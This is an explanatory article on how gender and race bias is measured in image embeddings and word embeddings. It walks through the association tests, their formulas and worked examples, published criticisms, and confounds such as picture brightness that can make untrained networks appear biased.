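# Gender and race bias in image embeddings, and how it compares with bias in language models

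## What image embeddings are, and the word tests that came first

An image embedding is a list of numbers, typically a few hundred to a few thousand, that a computer model uses to represent a picture. Pictures with similar content get similar lists, so photo software can find every beach in a collection by comparing lists instead of pixels. Developers can also build new systems on lists that somebody else's model computes. The similarities between lists can reflect social associations as well. If the lists for pictures of men are more similar to those for offices, and the lists for pictures of women more similar to those for homes and children, every system built on those embeddings receives that pattern as part of its input.

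Researchers measured such associations in words before images. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) adapted a psychological test designed for people to embeddings of English words. *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases* (Steed and Caliskan, 2021) applied the method to images.

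### From pixels to an embedding

A model receives a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A small picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, and no single number means much, since the same white pixel could come from a wedding dress or a snowfield. An image classifier passes the grid through a stack of layers, each computing new numbers from the previous layer's output. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers respond to larger shapes and whole objects. Near the end, the model averages over all positions in the picture, which leaves a fixed-length list of numbers called the embedding. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, the embedding has 2,048 entries. The part of the model that produces the embedding is called the encoder.

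The last layer uses the embedding to choose a category. It has a list of 2,048 weights for each category. It multiplies each entry of the embedding by the matching weight, adds up the products, and chooses the category with the highest total. The usual classifier for ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled web photographs, does this for 1,000 categories. Such simple arithmetic can distinguish violins from cellos only if the encoder has already put their embeddings in different regions. A single entry of an embedding rarely has a meaning a person could name, and the information is in the positions of embeddings relative to one another.

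The standard measure of that is cosine similarity, which runs from -1 to 1 and captures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products, and the bottom multiplies their lengths. For the two-number lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each list has length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (6, 8), the similarity is exactly 1 because the lists point in the same direction, and the second list's greater length has no effect. A similarity of 0 means that the two lists are at a right angle.

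Training an encoder takes a lot of data and computing, so developers often reuse existing ones. The method that needs the least computing is to leave the encoder unchanged and train only a new last layer. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, trained an encoder without labels, added a new last layer and reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, matching a ResNet-50 trained with labels from the start. When they instead adjusted the whole network using labels for just 1% of the pictures, the right category was among its top five predictions 85.8% of the time.

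Chatbots also use encoders to process images. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested 210 combinations of 70 encoders and three language models. They trained the language models and a connecting layer, so the existing encoder determined what visual information the language model received. Steed and Caliskan point to HireVue, a company that used similar pre-trained models to assess job candidates from video interviews. A pattern in one encoder can thus enter many products whose builders never saw the training pictures. Finding out whether it changes what those products do requires separate measurements.

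### How encoders get their training

The oldest way to train an image encoder uses category labels. People mark each training picture as, for example, a violin, a bee or a bus, and the training procedure adjusts the whole network whenever the last layer picks the wrong category. The encoder therefore learns to separate pictures that have different labels.

Self-supervised training does without the labels and makes a task out of the pictures themselves. In SimCLR, the method of Chen and colleagues, the computer makes two altered copies of every picture by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. Training then pulls the embeddings of the two copies together and pushes the copies of different pictures apart. For one copy i and its partner j the quantity to minimise is

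loss(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

Here sim is cosine similarity, z is the list of numbers that the network outputs for a copy, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss penalizes wrong copies that are similar to the one being matched. The sum runs over every other copy in the batch. With 8,192 pictures in a batch, each copy has one right partner and 16,382 wrong ones. The choice of alterations matters a good deal because two crops of one photograph usually share a palette. Without colour distortion, a network can match them by colour alone and need not learn to recognize shapes or objects.

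Two relatives of SimCLR appear often in bias studies, MoCo and DINO. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) notes that MoCo draws its wrong partners from a running store of recent embeddings, which SimCLR does not need. DINO uses no wrong partners. It trains a network to reproduce the output of a slowly changing copy of itself that receives a different view of the same picture. *EA-Swin* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated video, describes this as self-distillation without labels and credits it with producing semantically meaningful features.

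Other self-supervised models predict missing pixels. iGPT (Image GPT) borrows its design from the language model GPT-2. It shrinks a picture to 32 by 32 pixels, arranges them in a sequence, and predicts each pixel from those before it, much as GPT-2 predicts the next word. MAE, the masked autoencoder, hides most of a picture and reconstructs the hidden patches from the rest. Social patterns could enter these models without labels, because a model filling in the lower half of a portrait will make smaller errors if its embeddings encode which clothes usually appear below which faces.

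Anyone who tests such a model has to choose which layer's output to use as the embedding, and a different choice can give a different result for the same model. In iGPT, the final layer specialises in predicting the next pixel, so Steed and Caliskan used the 20th of its 48 layers, because classifiers work best on output from around that depth. They averaged the output over all positions, which gave 1,536 numbers per picture. SimCLR has a small extra network at the end, which its developers discard after training. The embedding in general use is the list of 2,048 numbers just before that network, so the training loss never directly set the cosine similarities that a tester computes from it.

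Captions provide another training signal. The best-known image-text model is CLIP, introduced by Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They trained it on 400 million pictures from the internet with their accompanying text. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce embeddings in the same space. For each batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity of the N real pairs and lowers that of the N² − N wrong combinations. The batch size was 32,768, so each step included more than a billion wrong combinations. Training directly adjusted the similarities that a tester computes from CLIP's final embeddings, which is not true of SimCLR.

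A shared space for images and text lets a model classify a picture by comparing it with written labels. The user writes the possible labels, the text encoder embeds them, and the picture gets the label whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to its own. Radford and colleagues matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet this way without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that model was trained on. The user can write any label, including "nurse" or "criminal", and one label always comes out nearest, even when none of them fits. With CLIP, a bias tester can also represent an idea such as "career" with the word itself, whereas an image-only model requires pictures to stand for it.

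The method is still in use. *Clipstral* (2026) presents an image-text model from the company Mistral that uses the same loss as CLIP. Its training pictures come from a pool of about 7.6 billion captioned images, and it represents each picture by 1,024 numbers. Bordes, Pang and colleagues (2024) stress in *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* that developers also combine training methods. Their example, FLAVA, learns both to match pictures with captions and to reconstruct hidden parts.

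### From reaction times to word embeddings

The bias tests for all these models derive from a test for people, the Implicit Association Test (IAT). *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz, 1998) introduced it with a thought experiment. It is easy to say "hello" to male faces and male names, and "goodbye" to female faces and female names. If you must instead say "hello" to male faces and female names, and "goodbye" to female faces and male names, you will slow down or make mistakes, because the pairing conflicts with an association you already have.

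The real test uses two keys on a keyboard. A participant first practises sorting flower names to one key and insect names to the other, then does the same with pleasant and unpleasant words. Next, the participant does both tasks at once, with flowers and pleasant words sharing a key. The flowers and insects then swap keys, and the participant repeats the combined task with insects and pleasant words together. The test measures the difference in speed between the two combined tasks. In the race version, White participants who described themselves as unprejudiced were faster when White names shared a key with pleasant words than when Black names did.

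Researchers have disagreed ever since about how much an IAT score reveals about a person. Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021), in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, report an average correlation of 0.50 between people's scores on separate occasions. They consider that high enough to compare groups but too low to diagnose an individual from a single sitting. They also recommend reading "implicit" as "measured indirectly", which leaves open whether the association is unconscious.

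Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan replaced the participant with a set of word embeddings, and reaction time with cosine similarity. They used GloVe, a published set of embeddings that represents each of 2.2 million words and other strings by 300 numbers. The numbers come from counts of how often words occur within ten words of each other in 840 billion words of web text. Their Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, compares two sets of target words, such as male and female names, on two sets of attribute words, such as career and family words. For each name, it takes the average cosine similarity to the career words minus the average to the family words. It then divides the difference between the two sets of names by the spread to get an effect size, d. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

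Caliskan and colleagues began with morally neutral associations. In the IAT, 32 people associated flowers with pleasant words more strongly than they did insects, with an effect size of 1.35. The effect size in the word embeddings was 1.50. In the embeddings, names common among European Americans were also closer to pleasant words than names common among African Americans were, with an effect size of 1.41. Male names were closer to career words and female names to family words, with an effect size of 1.81. Caliskan and colleagues reproduced every human association they tested, but they tested only those for which they could find suitable word lists.

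The career test's effect size was 0.72 among the roughly 39,000 people who took it online and more than twice that in the embeddings, but Caliskan and colleagues warn against concluding that the embeddings are more than twice as biased, because the "subjects" of a WEAT are words. An IAT effect size describes variation in human response times, whereas a WEAT effect size describes variation among a handful of words. The career result rests on eight male names, from John to Bill, and eight female names, from Amy to Donna, according to the full lists in a 2016 draft of the paper. Repeating a WEAT on the same embeddings gives the same answer every time, so its uncertainty lies largely in whether other names would produce the same result. The researchers did repeat their tests on a second set of embeddings, built with another method from news text, and again found significant effects throughout.

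Their most informative result concerns occupations. They took 50 occupation words, computed how much closer each lay to female than to male words, and compared this with the percentage of women in each occupation in US labour statistics for 2015. The correlation was 0.90. "Nurse" and "librarian" lean female in the embeddings at least partly because most nurses and librarians are women and people write about them accordingly. The correlation does not show whether the embeddings exaggerate the real gap, because it would still be 0.90 if every occupation's score were twice as far from neutral.

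Later versions of the test are for language models that give a word a different embedding in each sentence. According to Steed and Caliskan, some versions embed a whole bland sentence, such as "This is a ..." with the target word filled in, and others use the embedding of the word alone, taken from within a sentence. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) keeps the WEAT word lists but uses the probabilities a model gives to words in template sentences, such as one about liking math.

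Caliskan and colleagues raised the possibility that the statistics of language reflect every implicit human bias. They called for a comparison with other channels, "especially the visual", and image embeddings make that comparison possible.

### What counts as bias

In machine learning, "bias" can mean any prior information that a system brings to a task. Association tests use a narrower definition, under which an embedding model is biased when its embeddings for one group of people lie closer to some idea than its embeddings for another group do. This includes both insulting and accurate associations. A link between "nurse" and women counts as a bias even where it matches labour statistics, and a test alone cannot determine whether it should be removed.

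Unequal error rates are a different problem from biased associations. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is the standard example. It tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph of their face. The programs misjudged at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. An error rate compares a system's answers with correct answers, and there is no correct answer for how close a face should be to "pleasant". Either problem can occur without the other. A program may fail on darker-skinned women because it had few such faces to train on, even if its embeddings place those faces no closer to unpleasant things than other faces. An encoder that supports equally accurate classification for everyone may still place women closer to "family" than men.

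An association between words is also not the same as harm to a person. In a field experiment, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent out nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Résumés with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview invitation than those with African American names. Losing interviews because of a name is a harm. Caliskan and colleagues ran names from that experiment through their test and found an association: the European American names were closer to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50. They offer this as support for the view that implicit bias helps explain the employers' choices. The support is fairly weak, because the result shows that web text and employers' choices have a similar bias but not whether the two are related.

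Gender and race labels for photographs come from someone who looked at the picture or from a search engine that matched it to a query, so they may not match how the person in it identifies. Steed and Caliskan collected pictures for their tests of combined race and gender with search terms based on categories such as "Black female". Results about Black women from such a test are therefore about pictures that other people or a search engine labeled as showing Black women.

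## Computing an association score

The iEAT needs four sets of test images. Two represent the targets (X and Y), such as men and women, and two represent the attributes (A and B), such as career and family. An encoder turns each picture into an embedding, and the rest of the calculation is the same as in the WEAT. In their gender-career test, Steed and Caliskan used 40 pictures for each target and 21 for each attribute. This gives 3,360 cosine similarities between target and attribute pictures, which the test reduces to an effect size, d, and a p value.

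### The formulas

Each target image w first gets a score of its own, which is its average similarity to the pictures in A minus its average similarity to the pictures in B:

s(w, A, B) = mean over a in A of cos(w, a) − mean over b in B of cos(w, b)

A photograph of a man with an average similarity of 0.45 to the career pictures and 0.40 to the family pictures scores 0.05. The effect size is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores together:

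d = [mean over x in X of s(x, A, B) − mean over y in Y of s(y, A, B)] / std over w in X ∪ Y of s(w, A, B)

The p value comes from a permutation test, which uses sums instead of averages:

S(X, Y, A, B) = sum over x in X of s(x, A, B) − sum over y in Y of s(y, A, B)

The tester pools the target images, splits the pool into two equal groups in every possible way, and recalculates S for each split. If it made no difference to the scores whether a picture showed a man or a woman, the real split would look like any other. The p value is the share of splits with a larger S than the real one:

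p = Pr[S(Xᵢ, Yᵢ, A, B) > S(X, Y, A, B)]

With six images per group there are 924 splits, which a computer can go through in an instant. With 40 per group there are about 10²³, so a program has to draw a random sample of them.

*Image Embedding Association Test (iEAT)*, by Steed and Caliskan, provides code for running the test, along with the test images and stored embeddings. Computing new embeddings requires the option `from_cache=False`, which turns off the stored ones.

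### A worked example

Suppose the three pictures in X score 0.05, 0.03 and 0.04, and the three in Y score 0.02, 0.00 and 0.01. The group means are 0.04 and 0.01, so the gap is only 0.03.

The mean of all six scores is 0.025, and the squared distances from it sum to 0.00175. Dividing that sum by 5, one less than the number of images, and taking the square root gives a sample standard deviation of 0.0187. So d is 0.03/0.0187, or about 1.60, twice the conventional threshold for a large effect. Dividing by 6 instead gives a d of 1.76. The published formula does not specify which divisor to use, but with 80 images the choice changes d by less than 1%.

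For the p value, S is 0.12 − 0.03 = 0.09. There are 20 ways to split six images into a first and a second group of three. None gives a larger S, because X already holds the three highest scores. The formula counts only splits with a larger S, so it gives p = 0, which is too low because the real split is itself one of the 20. If ties count, p is 1/20, or 0.05, the lowest value possible with three images per group. With four per group, the minimum is 1/70, or about 0.014. Steed and Caliskan's disability test had only four pictures per group, so if ties count, it could not have reached 0.01 however strong the association was.

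### What d and p leave out

Multiplying all six scores by ten would leave d at 1.60. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak, 2023) illustrates the WEAT with scores of 0.5 for "he", 0.3 for "man", −0.6 for "woman" and −0.3 for "she". The gap between the male and female averages is 0.85, about 28 times the gap in the example above, but d is almost the same, at 1.66 with the sample standard deviation.

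A stronger association can lower d. If the first picture in X scored 0.15 instead of 0.05, the gap would more than double, to 0.063, but the spread would grow faster and d would fall to 1.15. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*, found that with a smaller selection of job titles in the language model DistilBERT, the stereotypically male and female jobs were further apart, yet d was lower.

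They also proved that d must lie between −2 and 2 when the groups are the same size and the standard deviation divides by the full number of items. It reaches 2 only when every item in X has one score and every item in Y has another. The maximum is slightly lower with the sample standard deviation (1.83 for six images) and can be higher when the groups differ in size. The usual thresholds for small and large effects come from a different version of d, which divides by the spread within each group and has no maximum. In the worked example that spread is 0.01, so this version of d would be 3.

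A d of zero does not rule out bias either. If each group has one picture that scores 0.05 and one that scores −0.05, the scores cancel out and d is zero. If every picture in both groups scores exactly 0.04, all the pictures lean the same way, but d is undefined because there is no spread to divide by. Schröder and colleagues conclude that the WEAT is useful for confirming a bias but not for measuring its size, and that testers should always report p alongside d.

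Reporting the raw gap as well helps, but it has a limit of its own. Write â for the average of the attribute embeddings in A after scaling each to length 1, and b̂ for the same average in B. The score then becomes

s(w, A, B) = cos(w, â − b̂) × ‖â − b̂‖

A picture's score can't exceed the distance between the two attributes in the model being tested. A gap of 0.03 is therefore more remarkable in a model that places career and family pictures close together than in one that places them far apart.

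As with the WEAT, the size of d cannot be compared with human results. Steed and Caliskan compare only the signs.

The permutation test is also one-sided. It detects only bias in the direction the tester expected, so a strong bias in the opposite direction gives a p value near 1, which is easy to mistake for evidence of no bias. A two-sided test counts every split whose S is at least as far from zero as the observed S, in either direction. In the worked example, this doubles p to 0.10.

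### Which layer to use

The formulas work on the output of any layer. Steed and Caliskan took iGPT's embeddings from its 20th layer, partly because they expected embeddings good for recognising objects to contain more social bias. Stereotyped pictures tend to pair people with particular objects, such as men with sports equipment. To check, they repeated their tests on the output of the last layer.

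| Targets | Attributes | 20th layer, d (p) | Last layer, d (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 0.34 (0.07) | −0.32 (0.91) |
| Men, women | Career, family | 0.62 (below 0.01) | 0.04 (0.44) |
| Men, women | Science, liberal arts | 0.44 (0.02) | 0.37 (0.06) |
| Thin people, fat people | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.67 (below 0.001) | −0.84 (0.97) |
| White people, Black people | Tools, weapons | 0.86 (0.07) | −1.64 (1.00) |

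In the last layer, the career bias nearly vanishes and the weapon bias reverses, with White people now closer to weapons. One-sided tests can hide a reversal like this. The p value of 1.00 looks like no bias, but a two-sided test would have given a p value of about 0.01 or lower.

A claim that iGPT is biased is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the layer. The last layer also fails to place flowers closer than insects to pleasant pictures, so it may simply represent the content of pictures poorly. For SimCLRv2, a later version of SimCLR, classifiers trained on the pooled output used in the study are more than 10% more accurate than those trained on the output of the discarded extra network. The study compares layers only for iGPT.

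A tester studying a particular product should use the layer that the product takes its embeddings from. Otherwise, the layer that works best for classification is a reasonable default, provided the tester chooses it before seeing the bias results. The choice is easier with CLIP because only its final image and text embeddings lie in a shared space.

### Scoring one written concept

That shared space allows a simpler test with no second attribute. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, embed a word such as "sailor" with CLIP's text encoder and compare it with a set F of pictures of women and a set M of pictures of men. For a concept c, the score is

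d(c) = [mean over x in F of cos(x, c) − mean over y in M of cos(y, c)] / std over w in F ∪ M of cos(w, c)

A positive score means that the word is closer to the pictures of women. If three pictures of women have similarities of 0.25, 0.23 and 0.24 to "nurse", and three pictures of men have 0.22, 0.20 and 0.21, then d is again 1.60. Caliskan and colleagues applied essentially the same measure to occupation words in 2017, using gendered words instead of pictures.

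Because each concept needs only one word, a tester can score thousands of them. Girrbach and colleagues began with a published list of 3,488 social categories, including "client" and "homeowner", and kept the 2,261 that passed their filters. One filter required a category to appear at least 100 times in the training captions. They repeated the measurement with three sets of pictures, one containing only faces, to see how much the choice of pictures mattered.

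Without the second attribute, the score can reflect a general difference between the sets of pictures. If the pictures of women happen to be sharper and for that reason lie closer to almost any text, every concept will lean female. The full test removes such a difference by subtracting B, but here the tester has to look for it, for example by scoring neutral words such as "person" or "photograph". The order of the concepts is safer to interpret than whether one score is above or below zero.

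### Separating the four associations

Even in the full test, a positive d means only that X is more strongly associated with A, relative to B, than Y is. It doesn't show which association produced the result. In the worked example, the pictures in Y have a mean score of 0.01, so they too are slightly closer to A than to B.

Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024), in *ML-EAT*, deal with this by reporting results at three levels. The first is the ordinary d. The second gives each target group its own effect size. For a group T, it takes the average similarity of each attribute item to the whole group, u(T, a) = mean over t in T of cos(t, a), and compares the two attributes:

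d(T, A, B) = [mean over a in A of u(T, a) − mean over b in B of u(T, b)] / std over x in A ∪ B of u(T, x)

The permutation test at this level shuffles the attribute items instead of the targets. The third level lists the average cosine similarity for each of the four pairings, with its standard deviation. The table below gives five of the results, with asterisks marking significant effects. The first three results are for names in GloVe word embeddings, and the last two compare pictures with words in CLIP.

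| Test (X, Y; A, B) | d | d for X alone | d for Y alone | X–A | X–B | Y–A | Y–B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, old names; pleasant, unpleasant | 1.21* | 1.09* | 0.94* | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Male, female names; career, family | 1.81* | 0.31 | −1.39* | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| European American, African American names; pleasant, unpleasant | 1.40* | 0.46 | −0.31 | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
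| White, Black people in CLIP; pleasant, unpleasant | 1.05* | −1.27* | −1.40* | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| The same, with a longer text prompt | −1.20* | −0.94* | −0.87* | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

Only two of the ten original word tests, flowers against insects and instruments against weapons, show the pattern that people usually read into a positive d, which is that X goes with A and Y goes with B. Old people's names, for example, are closer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones, just less so than young people's names. African American names have almost no similarity to either list, which Wolfe and colleagues attribute to a shortage of such names in the training text.

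The CLIP rows show that a large d can come from a very small gap. When Wolfe and colleagues put "a picture that brings to mind" before each attribute word, the bias flipped from favouring White people to favouring Black people, and d was large and significant both with and without the phrase. Yet none of the four averages moved by more than 0.01, and the gap computed from the rounded averages is zero in both rows. At the second level, both groups remained closer to the unpleasant words.

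The third level can also show when cosine similarity is of little use. In the smallest GPT-2 language model, every average was 0.97 or higher because all the embeddings point in nearly the same direction, so an effect size computed from such small differences means little.

The second level also needs care, because for male names it compares career words with family words, and family words may lie closer to personal names in general. The table shows no significant career association for men, but male names are still twice as similar to career words as female names are (0.18 against 0.09), so it is best to read the four averages both across and down.

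### Objections to the formula

The best-known criticism comes from Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), who argue in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* that the WEAT systematically overestimates bias. Their first argument concerns word frequency. In GloVe and skip-gram, the embeddings of common words tend to have greater length ‖v‖, and cosine similarity divides by that length. Suppose "door" has length 2 and a dot product of 4 with each of two attribute words, meaning it is equally related to both in the training text. If the attribute words have lengths 4 and 5, the cosine similarities are 0.5 and 0.4, and "door" appears biased. Ethayarajh and colleagues accept that this rarely matters for pairs such as "man" and "woman", which are about equally common, but they see more risk with pleasant and unpleasant words.

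The second argument is that with one word in each target set, d is always 2 or −2, however small the gap between the two scores, because the standard deviation is always half that gap. Ethayarajh and colleagues could make "door" come out as more male than "curtain" by choosing "masculine" and "feminine" as the attribute words, or as more female by choosing "woman" and "man". They reported a p value of 0 both times.

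The first argument is much weaker for images, because its proof relies on how GloVe and skip-gram models compress a table of word co-occurrences, which image encoders do not do. In CLIP, cosine similarity is the natural quantity to test because training adjusts it directly. Wolfe and colleagues point out that a bias in CLIP's similarities necessarily carries over to its classifications when it labels pictures by comparing them with written labels.

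The second argument applies to images, but mainly when the sets are tiny. The test gives a p value of 0 only if it ignores ties. Two words can be split in only two ways, so if ties count, p is at least 0.5 and the result is not significant. The score is still sensitive to the choice of attributes, although less so with larger sets.

Ethayarajh and colleagues propose a replacement, the relational inner product association (RIPA). It takes the differences between paired words, such as "man" minus "woman", finds the main direction b that they share, and multiplies a word's embedding by it:

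RIPA(w) = w · b

RIPA has the advantage that, for skip-gram embeddings, researchers can calculate the expected score from the training text alone. In embeddings trained on Wikipedia, 200 neutral words were on average no more gendered than in the text, but stereotyped words such as "nurse" had stronger gender associations. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) notes the drawback that RIPA needs pairs. "Man" and "woman" form a pair, but a sunset and a morgue, two of the subjects that Steed and Caliskan used for pleasant and unpleasant pictures, do not. For photographs of people, a tester would need pairs of pictures that differ only in gender.

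*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) partly defends the original test, the WEAT. Its inventors meant it to indicate that human-like associations exist in embeddings, and others only later used it to predict bias. The criticisms weaken the case for this later use more than for the original one.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak object to the averaging. Each score s is already an average over many attribute words, and averages vary less than the individual similarities, so dividing by the spread of the scores can make a weak pattern look strong. They generated random similarities with no bias and showed one sample with a d of 1.27 and a low p value, although its individual similarities had no clear pattern. But they picked that sample because it was unusual, and any test will occasionally find bias in unbiased data. Steed and Caliskan regrouped their flower-insect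 images at random 1,000 times and got p values below 0.1 in 10.3% of cases and below 0.01 in 1.2%, about as often as chance predicts.

The objection does point to a real weakness, however. The permutation test shuffles only the target images, so p does not account for the chance that 21 other career images would have given a different result. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak use a statistical model that keeps every individual similarity and adds neutral words for comparison. With the short word lists common in this research, they usually found no strong reason to claim a systematic bias. A simpler precaution for the iEAT is to redraw the attribute images at random many times, repeat the test each time, and report the range of d.

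## Choosing test images and ruling out false positives

All of these calculations start with someone choosing four sets of pictures. A photograph can represent pleasantness only by showing something in particular, such as a beach or a baby, whereas a word can name it directly. An encoder may also respond to the photograph's colours, lighting or background. When Steed and Caliskan typed "pleasantness" into Google Image Search, they got mostly cartoons and pictures of the word itself. They caution that a positive result strictly applies only to the pictures in the test. It extends to an idea such as pleasantness only if the pictures represent that idea well.

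### Where the iEAT pictures came from

Steed and Caliskan stayed close to the IATs they wanted to replicate, reusing the original pictures where an IAT had them, with two exceptions. The weapon test's pictures included outdated objects such as a cutlass and a Walkman, so they added a second version with modern objects. The disability test used abstract symbols, which they replaced with photographs of people.

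When an IAT used words, they collected about five pictures for each word. The eight words for men, including "father" and "grandpa", gave 40 pictures. For valence, they chose words that were easy to picture and that college students had given extreme ratings in a 1986 study by Bellezza, Greenwald and Banaji. The pleasant set has 55 pictures for 11 words, including "baby", "ocean" and "sunset", and the unpleasant set has 55 pictures for words such as "morgue", "jail" and "vomit".

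Steed and Caliskan looked first in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs sorted into 100 categories, but it covered only three of the more than 105 words they needed to illustrate. For the rest, they took the first suitable results from Google Image Search. A suitable picture showed only the object, person or scene in question, was not a cartoon, and had no text or watermark. Objects and people had to appear against a plain background. For "family", they accepted only pictures with equal numbers of men and women. Otherwise, pictures of women could lie close to the family pictures simply because both showed women.

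They did not apply the same care to the flowers and insects test, which was meant to show that the method works. The pleasant words include "flower" and the unpleasant words include "roach", so a model can do well partly because flowers look alike and insects look like cockroaches. The pleasant list also includes "butterfly", which has the opposite effect. Passing this test is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that an embedding captures pleasantness.

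The source of the pictures also determined how many each test used. Tests with the original IAT pictures have between 4 and 10 per target, and most of those built from word lists have 35 or 40. Steed and Caliskan suspect that the small sets explain why seven of their 15 replications had no significant result.

Results can depend heavily on the choice of test images. With six pictures each of European Americans and African Americans, iGPT's embeddings placed the African Americans closer to pleasant pictures (d = −0.62), though the difference was well within chance. With 40 newly collected pictures each of White and Black people and the same valence words, the same model's embeddings placed the White people closer to pleasant pictures (d = 1.16, p < 0.001).

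Search results also have a demographic skew. Steed and Caliskan expect searches for "man" or "grandpa" to return mostly White people, because the results reflect what is typical of the web. They base this on an analogy with the human IATs, where the names are mostly European American, and give no count. They predicted that the skew would make their tests underestimate bias, because they expected stereotypes about women and science to be stronger for women who are not White.

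Their results only partly support the prediction. When they used photographs of equal numbers of White and Black people, iGPT's career effect rose from 0.62 to 0.81, but its science effect fell from 0.44 to zero. The balanced sets contained different photographs, so the racial mix may not be the only reason for either change.

### Thirteen biases in a network that had learned nothing

Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo (2022), in *A study on the distribution of social biases*, raised a more serious problem. To compare training methods, they ran 39 association tests with Steed and Caliskan's pictures on a range of ResNet-50 networks. As a baseline, they included untrained networks with random weights, which can't have learned stereotypes from photographs. Yet 13 of the 39 tests showed a significant bias in the untrained networks' final embedding.

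This is possible because a network with random weights still performs the same calculation on every picture, so pictures with similar pixels produce similar outputs. The test then shows an association whenever the pictures of one group resemble the pictures of one attribute, for any reason.

To find the reason, Sirotkin and colleagues shuffled the pixels in one pair of picture sets, such as the weapons and the tools, and left the other pair intact. Shuffling removes every face, object and texture from a photograph but keeps exactly the same pixel values. Of the 13 biases, 11 remained. The table gives seven of the results.

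| Targets | Attributes | Original pictures, d (p) | Shuffled pictures, d (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin people, fat people | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.88 (below 0.01) | 1.80 (below 0.01) |
| Light skin, dark skin | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.40 (below 0.01) | 1.01 (0.03) |
| White people, Black people | Pleasant, unpleasant | 0.95 (below 0.01) | 1.29 (below 0.01) |
| White women, Black women | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.36 (below 0.01) | 1.59 (below 0.01) |
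| Lincoln, Trump | Pleasant, unpleasant | 0.98 (0.05) | 1.40 (below 0.01) |
| Men, women | Career, family | 0.62 (below 0.01) | −0.16 (0.76) |
| Black men, White women | Career, family | 0.89 (below 0.01) | −0.96 (0.99) |

Several of these associations became stronger once the pictures were unrecognisable. The Lincoln result is easy to understand because photographs of Lincoln predate colour film, so the two presidents' pictures differ in colour regardless of what a network has learned about either man.

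Only the two career results disappeared, so pixel values alone can't explain them. Learning can't explain them either, because the network was untrained. Some feature of the layout must be responsible, perhaps the outlines of clothing or the way the pictures are framed. Finding this problem required testing the untrained network, because shuffling alone would not have exposed it.

These numbers are close to published findings. Steed and Caliskan measured effects of 1.67 for weight, 1.26 for skin tone and 0.62 for gender and career in the trained iGPT, while the untrained ResNet-50 reached 1.88, 1.40 and 0.62. The two networks are built differently, so the match doesn't prove that iGPT's results are false. SimCLRv2, a trained ResNet, had slightly negative and insignificant effects for weight and skin tone, so training can also remove such an effect. But the pictures alone can produce effects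 of this size, so a positive result on these three tests is weak evidence of a learned bias until someone has ruled out the pictures as the cause.

### Brightness

Sirotkin and colleagues suspect that differences in brightness create a false association between skin tone and pleasantness. The pleasant pictures, such as beaches and sunrises, are brighter than the unpleasant ones, such as coffins and jails. Pictures of light-skinned people are also brighter than pictures of dark-skinned people.

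An encoder that measures only brightness can still appear to have a large racial bias on this test. Suppose an encoder measures a picture's average brightness b, on a scale from 0 to 1, and outputs the two numbers (b, 1 − b). Let the light-skinned faces have a brightness of 0.7, the dark-skinned faces 0.4, the pleasant pictures 0.8 and the unpleasant pictures 0.3. A light-skinned face then has a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the pleasant pictures and 0.72 to the unpleasant ones, for a score of about 0.26. A dark-skinned face has similarities of 0.74 and 0.98, for a score of about −0.24.

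Something similar may explain the weight result. On a white background, a thin figure leaves more white visible than a fat one, so the picture is brighter.

The first layers of trained networks respond to edges and patches of colour and, much like the untrained network, give similar outputs for pictures with similar colours. At the shallowest layer that Sirotkin and colleagues examined, 10 of 12 trained networks associated light skin with pleasant pictures, with d between 1.29 and 1.67. The same layer placed insects closer than flowers to pleasant pictures in all 12 networks, so it did not represent pleasantness. By the final layer, the skin-tone association was no longer significant in any of the networks.

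After training, the test with 40 White and 40 Black people was still positive at the final layer in 7 of the 12 networks, in the same direction as in the untrained network. This result may come partly from learned bias and partly from the pixels themselves, and the test cannot separate the two.

The evidence for brightness in particular is indirect, because shuffling also preserves contrast and colour, and any of the three could link the faces to the valence pictures. Settling the question would require a test with image sets that differ in valence but match in brightness.

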